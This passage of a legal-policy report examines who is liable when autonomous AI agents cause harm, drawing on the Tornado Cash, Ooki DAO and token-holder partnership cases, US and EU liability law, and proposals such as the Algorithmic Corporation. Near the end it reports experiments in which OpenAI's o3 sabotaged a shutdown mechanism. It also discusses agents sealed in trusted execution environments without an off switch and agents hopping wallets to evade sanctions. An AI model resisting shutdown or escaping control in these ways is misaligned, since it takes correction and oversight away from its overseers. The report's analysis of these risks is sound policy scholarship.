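Dutch police arrested Pertsev within days of the first sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He argued that he had written a privacy tool and could not control what others did with it. The judges answered that the mixer worked exactly as its developers had designed it, and that the developers could have built in a way to act against abuse. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody with an electronic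 tag to prepare his case.

The plaintiffs in Texas were helped by the fact that nobody could change the pools, but Pertsev, in the Netherlands, was not. The rulings are compatible because the Fifth Circuit considered who owned the code after its developers had given it up, while the Dutch court considered what the developers had done by creating and releasing it.

US prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The prosecutors relied heavily on the parts of Tornado Cash that the founders still ran or paid for, especially the website most people used to access the pools. Storm's lawyers replied that a business can't transmit money it never holds. The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the case go to trial.

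The law was not written with mixing programs in mind. Allen and colleagues describe 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, that distinguished ordinary users of virtual currency from exchangers and administrators. Under that guidance, only exchangers and administrators counted as money transmitters. Someone who publishes a mixing program and maintains its website does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

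In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of the licensing conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges, one of which was conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors could try him again on those two. Later that month Matthew Galeotti, who led the Justice Department's criminal division, announced that it would not bring new licensing charges of this kind where software is truly decentralized and its developer has no control over users' money. Another administration could drop that policy. In September Storm asked Failla to overturn his conviction.

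A mixer run by a person raises fewer legal questions. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, which took custody of customers' bitcoin. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service sufficiently reliable. The hard part of his case was proving that he ran the service, whereas prosecutors always knew who Storm was and argued about what he was responsible for.

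### What the sanctions did to use

The amount of money passing through Tornado Cash fell by more than 90% after the sanctions, although its pools worked as before. Outside companies caused much of the drop. GitHub took down the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts, though it restored the code within weeks. Infura and Alchemy, which connect many wallets to Ethereum, blocked requests to the contracts, and Circle froze the USDC held there. Several trading sites turned away wallets that had received money from Tornado Cash. People who knew how could still use the pools directly, but they might then have trouble spending the money elsewhere.

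These refusals did further damage because a mixer needs many users to hide the transactions of any one of them. When cautious users leave, those who remain are easier to trace, which gives them a reason to leave as well.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used blockchain records to study the change and found an immediate and lasting fall in transaction volume and user diversity. Some business came back, however, while the sanctions were still in force. Deposits in the first half of 2024 were higher than in the whole of 2023, according to the data company Flipside Crypto. Cryptocurrency prices had risen, so this comparison in dollars exaggerates the recovery in use.

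Some of the parties that assemble Ethereum's blocks also complied. Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues (2023), in *Blockchain Censorship*, found that 46% of blocks came from parties that intended to follow the sanctions. But a transaction needs only one willing block producer. If a share *c* of producers refuse it and each block's producer is picked at random, the transaction waits on average

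1 / (1 − *c*) blocks.

If 46% of block producers refuse a transaction, its average wait is 1.85 blocks instead of one, or 85% longer. Wahrstätter and colleagues measured the same average increase, from about 16 seconds to about 29. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so even if 99% of producers refused the transaction, it would go through in about 20 minutes on average. Producers could stop it completely only if they all refused it, or if the majority also rejected any block that contained it.

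The sanctions did not stop the code, as Hu and Rong say, but they made it less convenient to reach, left its users with fewer others to hide among, and made the money harder to spend afterwards.

Taking Tornado Cash off the list allowed American companies to deal with the pools again. Since then the biggest threat to the pools has been a weakness in their cryptography. Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* on 6 December 2026 that the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the blockchain's development, had urged people to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash and other privacy apps use a cryptographic system that is vulnerable to attacks from today's computers, though the foundation considers Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe. Developers would normally fix such a weakness with an update, but nobody can update the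 pools. Users therefore have to move their money themselves, and those who miss the warning may lose it.

### Ooki DAO: suing an organization without a leader

A smaller case tested whether people can escape the law by giving a large group control of a program. The company bZeroX, founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran smart contracts that let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders could vote to change the software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that the founders wanted to make the business "enforcement-proof".

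In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO in California for offering this trading illegally and failing to check its customers' identities. A lawsuit can't proceed until the defendant has received the papers, but the DAO had no office, directors or legal representative. The CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted them in its online forum, where members began discussing the case.

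Several crypto organizations objected that a DAO is a technology and not an organization that anyone can sue, and that a forum post isn't proper notice to the people behind it. Judge William Orrick told the CFTC to serve at least one identifiable token holder if it could, and it served Bean and Kistner. In December 2022 he ruled that this was sufficient notice and that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, the legal category for unregistered groups such as clubs.

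Nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO, so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment. He fined the DAO $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website closed. The case shows that courts can act against a group with no leader, but the court never heard two opposing parties fully argue what a DAO is. Closing a website makes a service harder to find but doesn't delete contracts from a blockchain, and fining a DAO doesn't settle whose money will pay the fine.

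The CFTC defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because this made people responsible for having voted, whatever the vote was about. This definition also gives holders a reason not to vote, which would leave fewer people paying attention to a program.

### Are token holders partners?

If a DAO is a general partnership, each partner may be personally liable for all its debts. People can form one without intending to, by running a business together for profit. Two California rulings let claims on this basis go ahead.

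The first case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, concerned the same trading system as Ooki DAO. A hacker had tricked one of its developers and stolen about $55 million, and some of the users who lost money sued. In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns ruled that the users had plausibly alleged that the token holders were in a partnership, since they could propose changes and vote on how to use the treasury.

The ruling in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* followed in November 2024. Lido pools people's ether to earn rewards for helping run Ethereum. Andrew Samuels had lost money on Lido's token and sued the DAO and four investment firms that held the token. Judge Vince Chhabria found that Samuels had plausibly described Lido as a business that people run, not a program that runs itself. He let the claims proceed against three of the firms, which had allegedly taken a meaningful part in running Lido, and dismissed the fourth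 because the complaint did not show that it had taken such a part.

At this stage judges assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so neither ruling decided that a token holder owed anyone money. The rulings also leave it unclear whether small holders could be liable. Someone with a few dollars' worth of tokens has a vote but almost no influence, and most holders of TORN never registered their tokens to vote.

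### What carries over to AI agents

Courts in these cases looked behind the software for people who ran it, profited from it or could change it. An AI agent may have people in each of these positions:

| Connection to the software | In the blockchain cases | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running it | Storm and the website; Sterlingov and his mixer | Whoever writes the agent's instructions or pays for its computer |
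| Profiting from it | TORN holders who collected relayers' fees | Whoever receives the agent's trading gains |
| Being able to change it | Voters in Ooki DAO | Whoever can update the harness or vote on the agent's behaviour |
| Giving people access to it | Infura, GitHub and Circle | Model companies, hosts, exchanges and social servers |

If the developer of the tip-posting agent deliberately sealed it inside a trusted execution environment with no off switch, the Fifth Circuit's reasoning might make the program harder to sanction as property, but it wouldn't protect the developer from prosecution. The Dutch court treated the lack of a safeguard as the developers' choice. The partnership rulings are more relevant to Spore.fun, where token holders vote on the purpose and characteristics of an agent's children. A holder who votes for a more aggressive child looks more like a partner than a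 holder who only hopes the token's price will rise.

But victims can't always hold software developers responsible for what strangers do with the software. Investors who had bought scam tokens on the exchange Uniswap couldn't identify the issuers, so they sued the company that developed the exchange. Failla, the judge in Storm's case, dismissed the suit in 2023. She compared it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone used the car to rob a bank. An appeals court upheld her ruling on the federal securities claims in 2025. If the tip-posting agent's followers sued the developers of the free harness it runs on, they would probably face a similar argument.

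Pressure on intermediaries carries over well to AI agents, and may work better against them than against the Tornado Cash pools, which have no model company or host that could cut them off.

### Where the comparison fails

A mixer performs the same operation for everyone, and anyone can read its code in advance. The person who deposits stolen money has decided to commit a crime. An AI agent, by contrast, selects its own actions, and its operator and developer may both be unable to predict them. If the tip-posting agent devised its scheme itself after its operator told it to make a profit, there may be no human criminal comparable to the Lazarus Group.

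This matters most in criminal law. Prosecutors charged Storm with conspiracy, which requires an agreement between people, and argued that he knew criminals were using the mixer. An operator who didn't know about an agent's scheme can't have agreed to it. Victims may still be able to sue the operator for negligence, which doesn't require proof that the operator knew. But the blockchain cases offer little guidance on how carefully someone has to supervise a program that makes its own decisions.

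The comparison also fails for sanctions. The Tornado Cash pools have permanent addresses, so OFAC could list them once and every company knew what to block. An agent can create a new wallet in less than a second and move its money there before a company updates its list. It could also read that it had been listed and change its behaviour, which a mixer can't do. Investigators can follow the transfer on the blockchain and add the new address, but they would have to do this again each time the agent moved its money.

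## Who is liable under present law when an agent causes harm?

US and European law treat an AI agent as something a person uses, so the person to sue is usually its operator, who generally has to answer for its posts and contracts. Harness authors and model developers are harder to hold liable, and people who run servers, relays or validators have strong legal protection. Victims have the least legal recourse when an agent loses their money and no human intended the loss.

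### Two victims, several defendants

Suppose the tip-posting agent falsely writes that a named analyst took bribes to criticize its token, and a follower loses $400 after buying the token. The analyst has a defamation claim, which can succeed against someone who was only careless. The follower has lost only money, and the law mainly protects people from that kind of loss when it results from deceit or a broken promise.

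| Defendant | Main legal theory | What the victim must prove | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Defamation, fraud or breach of contract | The operator's fault or broken promise, and the harm it caused | Finding the operator and showing what they knew |
| Harness author | Negligence or product liability | A careless design or a defect that caused the harm | The software is free, and the operator chose how to use it |
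| Model developer | Negligence, product liability or defamation | That the model caused the harm, not the harness or the instructions | Getting the evidence |
| Server operator | Defamation, or ignoring a report | In Europe, that the server knew and did nothing | Section 230 in the US; the hosting exemption in Europe |
| Relay, compute node or validator | Helping someone else do wrong | Knowledge and substantial help | They rarely know what they are carrying |

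### The operator

In the United States, the analyst has to prove that the post made a false statement of fact, reached other people and harmed the analyst's reputation. The analyst also has to prove fault, which for a private person usually requires showing only carelessness. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

Fault is harder to prove when an agent wrote the post, because the operator may never have read it. The analyst could argue that language models often invent facts, so it was careless to let one publish accusations about named people without review. That argument is reasonable for a private person, but a public figure would struggle to show that the operator knew about a falsehood in an unread post. An operator who ignores a complaint and leaves the agent running, as MJ Rathbun's did for six days, is in a weaker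 position if the agent attacks again.

Under agency law, an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is of limited use to victims of AI agents because, according to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is only an instrument of the person who uses it. Operators therefore can't blame their program as if it were a disobedient employee, but victims have to prove that the operator was careless. As a result, someone who gives a job to an AI agent may have less liability than someone who gives it to a person.

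A Canadian tribunal decided a simple case of this kind in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650.

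No court seems to have ruled yet on harm caused by an agent that posts or trades on its own. The closest decision from 2026 came in May, when a Munich district court held Google responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. According to the news report *German Courts Reshape Data Protection Landscape* (2026), the judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements and reasoned that users can't be expected to check them. The same reasoning could apply to an operator who sets up an account and lets an agent write its posts, though other courts don't have to follow this ruling.

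The follower's claim depends much more on what the operator intended. If the operator planned to push up the token's price with false tips and then sell, that is fraud. If the model devised the scheme itself, the follower would probably have to sue for negligence, but US courts generally don't award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. There is an exception for careless false information supplied in the course of business, but it usually applies only to information meant for a limited group, so it probably wouldn't cover a public post.

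Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, it is market manipulation to buy a token, publish an opinion about it and profit from the effect on its price without disclosing the conflict of interest. This rule fits the scheme closely, but it only covers tokens that a crypto trading platform has admitted to trading or been asked to admit, so it may miss the obscure tokens that are easiest to manipulate. Whether the follower could claim damages for a breach depends on national law.

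### Contracts that an agent makes

US contract law had rules for automated programs long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without human review. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew its terms. A federal law from 2000 also recognizes these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

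The official comments on the 1999 act describe an electronic agent as a tool and make its user generally responsible for the results. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within their preset instructions, but they foresaw that some might later act autonomously and allowed courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

If the tip-posting agent rents a server or sells a subscription, its operator therefore usually can't escape the contract by saying they never read it. A customer who accidentally orders 100 subscriptions instead of one can cancel if the agent gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they act promptly.

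The contract rules are of little help to the follower who lost $400. Free tips don't normally create a contract, and the follower bought the token from strangers on an exchange. A paying subscriber would have a better claim if, for example, the service had promised to disclose which tokens it held.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it can cover the operator, the harness author and the model company. It probably does not cover a server administrator who only hosted the agent's posts.

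The law only removes a defence, and victims still have to prove every part of their claim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presents the law more broadly as a way to ensure accountability when AI causes harm.

Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. They can also blame each other, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The operator of the tip-posting agent could not argue that the agent had defamed the analyst on its own initiative, but could argue that no reasonable person would expect an instruction to make a profit to lead to a false accusation of bribery. These two arguments are so similar that courts may have trouble separating them. The foreseeability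 argument should become harder to win as more agents attack people in public.

### Harness authors and model developers

A harness author is further from the harm. To win a negligence claim against the author, the analyst would have to show that careless design of the harness caused the post. The author would reply that the operator chose the instructions and let the agent publish without approval. Judge Failla's ruling in the Uniswap case supports this reply, but a harness that publishes without approval by default is easier to criticize than a neutral trading program. Free software licences usually disclaim liability, but a disclaimer doesn't bind a victim who never accepted the licence.

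Model developers have had mixed results in US courts. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and partly because Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless. The analyst's case would be stronger on the first point, since readers of a public post may well believe it. However, OpenAI had shown its false statement to only one user, whereas the tip-posting agent's operator had connected the model to a public account.

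The same month, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide go ahead against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI and against Google, which had allegedly supplied a component. The ruling makes it easier to argue that an AI application is a product, but it didn't decide whether either company was liable.

### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than AB 316, because victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

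The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software, including cloud software, as a product and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Companies that design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

The directive wouldn't help the analyst or the follower much, because it covers only death, injury, property damage and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the follower couldn't recover the $400. The analyst would need a medically recognized psychological injury, not just a damaged reputation. The directive would be more useful to someone whose commercial agent had deleted their family photos, if they had no backup and didn't use the files for work.

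The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish a harness are not liable under it. If a company builds that harness into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in the harness. The exemption does not apply if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. A hobbyist who assembles an agent for their own use generally hasn't put a product on the market, so there may be no manufacturer to sue for the assembled agent as a whole.

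If the directive does apply, it makes technical evidence easier to obtain. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can order defendants to present evidence in an understandable form. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. In most countries a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be a weak defence for a model that invents facts, since developers have known for years that models do this.

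The directive needs national laws to take effect, and many countries were late. When Reed Smith counted in late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company.

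The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that do require proof of fault. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so national law still governs claims like the analyst's. In October 2026, EU lawmakers were divided over whether to revive AI liability rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

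### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation. A person's duties under the Act depend mainly on whether they are a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The operator of the tip-posting agent could be both, because they assembled the agent and then used it to make money.

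An amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed several of the duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The table combines dates from Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) and from the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* with the start date for general-purpose models:

| Start date | Duty | Relevance to the tip-posting agent |
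|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; providers and deployers must promote AI literacy | A ban on harmful manipulation might apply if the losses were significant |
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models must document them | Applies to the model company |
| 2 December 2026 | More bans; systems from before August 2026 must mark their output under Article 50 | The marking duty applies to providers |
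| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as assessing a person's credit | Investment tips are not on the list of high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | None |

The high-risk rules would matter most for control. They require that a person be able to oversee and interrupt the system, and that deployers keep its logs for at least six months. An agent sealed inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) without an off switch would plainly break the human oversight requirement, but that requirement doesn't apply to an agent that only posts tips and trades.

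### Section 230 and American servers

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects Bluesky, a volunteer who runs a Mastodon server, and the owner of a Nostr relay. It also protects followers who repost the agent's accusation.

The protection continues even after the analyst reports the post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service doesn't become liable for defamation by leaving a post up after a complaint. An American administrator might remove the post out of decency or to avoid defederation, but doesn't have to fear a defamation suit. The law makes exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, among others.

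The operator may not be able to claim the same protection by arguing that the AI wrote the post, because Section 230 only covers information from another person or organization, and an AI agent is neither. Anyone partly responsible for developing the information also counts as its provider, which could include an operator who wrote the agent's instructions. The operator might argue that the model company provided the words, but the company would say the same about the operator. Courts haven't settled whether Section 230 covers text from a language model. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that it doesn't protect AI-generated content, but his remark was not a ruling.

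### What the Digital Services Act asks of a small server

European servers have weaker protection from liability than American ones. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is exempt from liability for an illegal post it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it has to remove the post or block access quickly to keep the exemption. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026) note in *When Hosting Becomes Doing* that losing the exemption doesn't automatically make a host liable, because the victim still needs a claim under some other law.

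German courts take a similar approach to complaints. In *Endurteil v. 20.01.2026* (2026), the Munich appeals court OLG München explained that someone who contributed only indirectly to another person's unlawful statement is not liable unless they breached a duty, such as a duty to check. How much they must check depends on what is reasonable in the case.

A small volunteer server in the EU has these main duties under the DSA:

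- **Contact.** It must publish contact details for authorities and users.
- **Rules.** Its terms must explain how it moderates posts.
- **Reports.** People must be able to report illegal content electronically, and the server has to tell them what it decided.
- **Reasons.** It must explain a removal or suspension to the account holder if it has their contact details. It doesn't have to do this for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so it can remove a spam bot without writing to its owner.
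- **Crimes.** It must tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

Small businesses are exempt from many other duties, and nearly every fediverse server is small enough to qualify. A host with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets doesn't have to publish transparency reports, run an internal appeals system, or take part in out-of-court disputes with its users. It is also exempt from the special rules on advertising, recommendation systems and the protection of minors.

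The DSA covers services normally provided for payment, which can include money from advertisers. It may not apply to a free hobby server that a volunteer pays for, but then the volunteer couldn't rely on its exemption from liability.

The compliance work can still be difficult for volunteers. Kollmann reports that Mastodon's developers discussed the DSA with Germany's Federal Network Agency several times in the first half of 2026. The developers have early plans to offer legal advice to administrators of other servers through a future non-profit.

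Federation makes more work for the victim because many servers may hold a copy of the false post. A report to one server gives only that server's administrator knowledge of the post. If the home server's administrator ignores the victim, or the server is in the United States, the victim may have to contact dozens of other administrators separately.

A host can also lose its exemption by taking an active role in what people see. Baneke and colleagues describe a June 2026 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a host may gain control over users' information if its algorithms decide what to show. A Frankfurt court applied similar reasoning to Meta's advertising auction and feed ranking in a case about fake ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*). These decisions create much less legal risk for a Mastodon server that shows posts in chronological order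 than for an app that selects posts for each reader.

### Does Russmedia change this?

In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a fake advertisement that offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. An unknown person had posted it on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. The company removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court had awarded her €7,000, but an appeals court had sided with the company because it was only a host.

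The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a controller of the woman's data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meaning it helped decide why and how to use the data. The hosting exemption therefore didn't excuse it from its data protection duties. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) lists duties that would be hard for any social network to meet. Before publication, the marketplace must find ads with sensitive data, check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes, and refuse the ad unless that person has consented or another exception applies. It must also try to prevent other websites from unlawfully copying such ads.

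The ruling has limited relevance to the tip-posting agent's victims. "Sensitive" data includes information about health, sex life, political opinions and religion, but not a false claim about bribes. The ruling would be more relevant if the agent had falsely claimed that the analyst was ill. It does not help the follower, who has no data protection claim. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, adds that hosts keep their immunity for unlawful content outside data protection.

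Volunteers who run servers have more reason to worry. Connected Places' *Federation Has a European Legal Problem* points out that Mastodon servers share several of the features that led the Court to call Russmedia a controller, such as anonymous posting and settings that determine where posts go. Many servers' privacy policies, copied from templates, even describe the server as a controller. A server that counts as one would need to screen posts and verify identities, which volunteers can hardly do. Federation exists mainly to send copies of posts to other servers, so a strict duty to prevent copying would require a server to leave the network.

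Connected Places considers Bluesky's app server the most likely controller, because it organizes posts and decides how to distribute them. Data hosts seem less likely to qualify, and relays only pass posts on. But if the app server's operator had to stop sensitive posts from spreading, the relay might have to stop relaying posts.

The ruling can be read more narrowly in several ways. Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts*, notes that the Court repeatedly mentioned Russmedia's own commercial purposes, which might leave non-commercial sites such as Wikipedia outside the ruling. She finds none of the seven arguments entirely convincing by itself. Woods notes that the duty to prevent copying requires effort but not guaranteed success.

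*Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026), by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, also gives volunteers some reassurance. It applies the ruling to social media platforms that spread personal content in their own interest, as they typically do when they rank posts for profit. A volunteer server without ads or ranking fits that test poorly. The paper also finds no general duty to monitor posts or identify users, and says that platforms normally can't screen private users' posts without a specific reason. This is one regulator's view, and courts may disagree. The law firm Loschelder (2026) expects the ruling to affect German politician Renate Künast's case against Meta over a false quotation, which Germany's highest civil court had not decided by June 2026.

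The commissioner takes a stricter view of accounts run by businesses or organizations, where platforms may have to identify the account holder to prevent the unlawful publication of sensitive data. This could give a large platform a reason to ask for the name behind a commercial AI agent.

### Relays, compute nodes and validators

People who supply infrastructure are usually liable only if they knowingly help someone do wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that terrorists' ordinary use of social media services did not make the companies liable for a terrorist attack. Liability required conscious and culpable participation. A validator who processes the tip-posting agent's trades along with thousands of others would be even harder to sue.

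A compute seller is in a similar position at first because a TEE hides what the agent is doing. This changes if the analyst can show the seller which job belongs to the agent and what the agent has published. In the EU, a seller who then keeps the job running might lose the hosting exemption, if a court accepts that renting out a machine counts as hosting. No court seems to have ruled on this.

**Money transmission.** Anyone who moves money for others in the United States may have to register with the Treasury's FinCEN, check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. FinCEN's 2013 guidance exempts ordinary users from these duties, and Allen and colleagues note that it counts miners who spend what they have mined as users. Guidance from 2019 distinguishes suppliers of software or network tools from people who transmit money.

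The tip-posting agent's operator is a user as long as the agent trades with the operator's own money. If followers sent it money to pass on to other people, the operator could become a money transmitter. A validator that only confirms transactions normally would not be one. Even if the operator broke these rules, the follower couldn't use the violation to recover the $400, because the government enforces the rules and they don't give customers a right to sue.

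### Does the law have no answer?

It is too simple to say that the law has no answer to autonomous agents, because different cases fail at different points:

| Case | Does a rule apply? | Can the victim find a defendant? | Can a court enforce its judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent defames the analyst, and its operator is known | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The agent defames the analyst, and its operator is anonymous | Yes | Only if someone has useful records | Only after finding the operator |
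| The operator planned the scheme that cost the follower $400 | Yes, fraud | Depends on the records | Depends on what the operator owns |
| The model devised the scheme, and the operator was careless | Often not | Possibly, but this may not help | There may be nothing to enforce |
| The agent's developer is known, but its money is in a TEE wallet | Yes, if the developer was at fault | Yes | Only against the developer's other property |

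The clearest case where no liability rule applies is financial loss from a scheme that no human intended. Negligence law was already reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, but agents make this gap more important by letting people profit from deception they didn't plan. Lawmakers deliberately left another gap when they exempted volunteers' free software to protect open-source development.

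**A rule applies, but the victim can't find the defendant.** US courts let victims sue an unnamed person and demand records from companies that may know who it is. Judges usually want some evidence that the claim has merit before they allow those demands. If the suit costs $3,000 in legal fees, the follower who lost $400 would lose money even by winning, unless the court also made the operator pay the fees. Thirty followers with the same loss would together have $12,000 at stake and a better reason to sue.

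**A court can't enforce its judgment.** The operator may have no money, or may have put it where nobody can reach it. Enforcement can also fail across borders. A 2010 US law bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment against an online service if Section 230 would have protected that service. A European analyst could therefore win at home against an American server that ignored a report and still be unable to collect in the United States.

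## What new rules and legal forms have been proposed?

Most proposals would give victims someone to sue, whether by registering agents, putting them inside companies or making model developers pay, but few would help anyone stop an agent. Many also work only if the operator takes part, and an operator who plans to cheat people has a strong reason not to.

The table shows how far each proposal would close the accountability gap (nobody can be found to answer for the agent) and the incapacitation gap (acting against that person doesn't stop it):

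| Proposal | What it would create | Accountability gap | Incapacitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Corporation | A company that people own and AIs run | Closed for registered agents | Open, unless a court can seize what the agent runs on |
| Limited legal personality | An agent that victims can sue directly | Victims get a defendant, but not a human one | Open, unless someone can freeze its funds |
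| ETHOS | A global register with certificates and compulsory insurance | Closed for registered agents | Narrower, if services refuse agents without a certificate |
| Inheritance standard | A human owner and an heir for every agent | Stays closed after the operator dies | Open |
| Protocol rules | Blockchains and services that reject forbidden actions | Open | Narrower, because some actions fail |
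| Developer liability | A duty on model companies to pay for some harm | Closed if the developer is a known company | Open |

### The Algorithmic Corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an imaginary case set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap, short-lived agents. Three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Nobody can work out which program chose that route or how many agents took part.

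Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an action to the human behind it, which a court needs before it can make anyone pay. "Thick" identification establishes which programs belong together as one agent with consistent goals. A court would need this to penalize the agent itself, since fining the wrong agent won't deter the one responsible.

Their answer to both is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) sums up as "Owned by humans, run by AIs." It could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. For the tip-posting agent, it would work like this:

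1. The operator registers a company and discloses who owns it. If the operator sells the company, the sale takes effect only after a public record shows it, as with land.
2. The company receives a unique identifier and a secure digital certificate.
3. The operator gives the certificate to a managing AI, which can grant limited permissions to other AIs.
4. The agent presents the certificate when it rents a server or makes a trade, and the law treats the action as the company's. Without the certificate, the company has legally done nothing.

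A follower could then look up the company, sue it and collect from its assets. The owners might also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing its owners, so the A-corp would be more open about its owners than many companies that humans run.

The certificate works better for contracts than for posts, because a seller can refuse an unsigned order, but a false accusation harms the analyst even if it is unsigned. Unless social apps also required a certificate, the agent could trade under its own and publish the accusation from an account without one.

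The company may also have too little money to cover the losses. If it owns $500 and thirty followers have lost $400 each, they get about $17 apiece unless the court also makes the owner pay.

The case for thick identity rests on a prediction about incentives. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so an AI that manages a company should share control only with programs that have the same goals. Companies whose managers share control with other programs will lose their money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents and to obey the law because damages would cost them resources.

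No A-corp exists to test this. The closest evidence in the paper comes from experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on what happens to its copies, but not that a model would weigh a fine against the profit from fraud.

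### Suing the owners need not stop the agent

Hu and Rong agree that an A-corp would give courts a defendant, but object that punishing its owners doesn't by itself stop an agent that runs a downloadable model inside TEEs on a decentralized compute market. They compare the owners to the people who oversee semi-automated machines. The researcher Madeleine Elish called such people a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for failures they could barely control.

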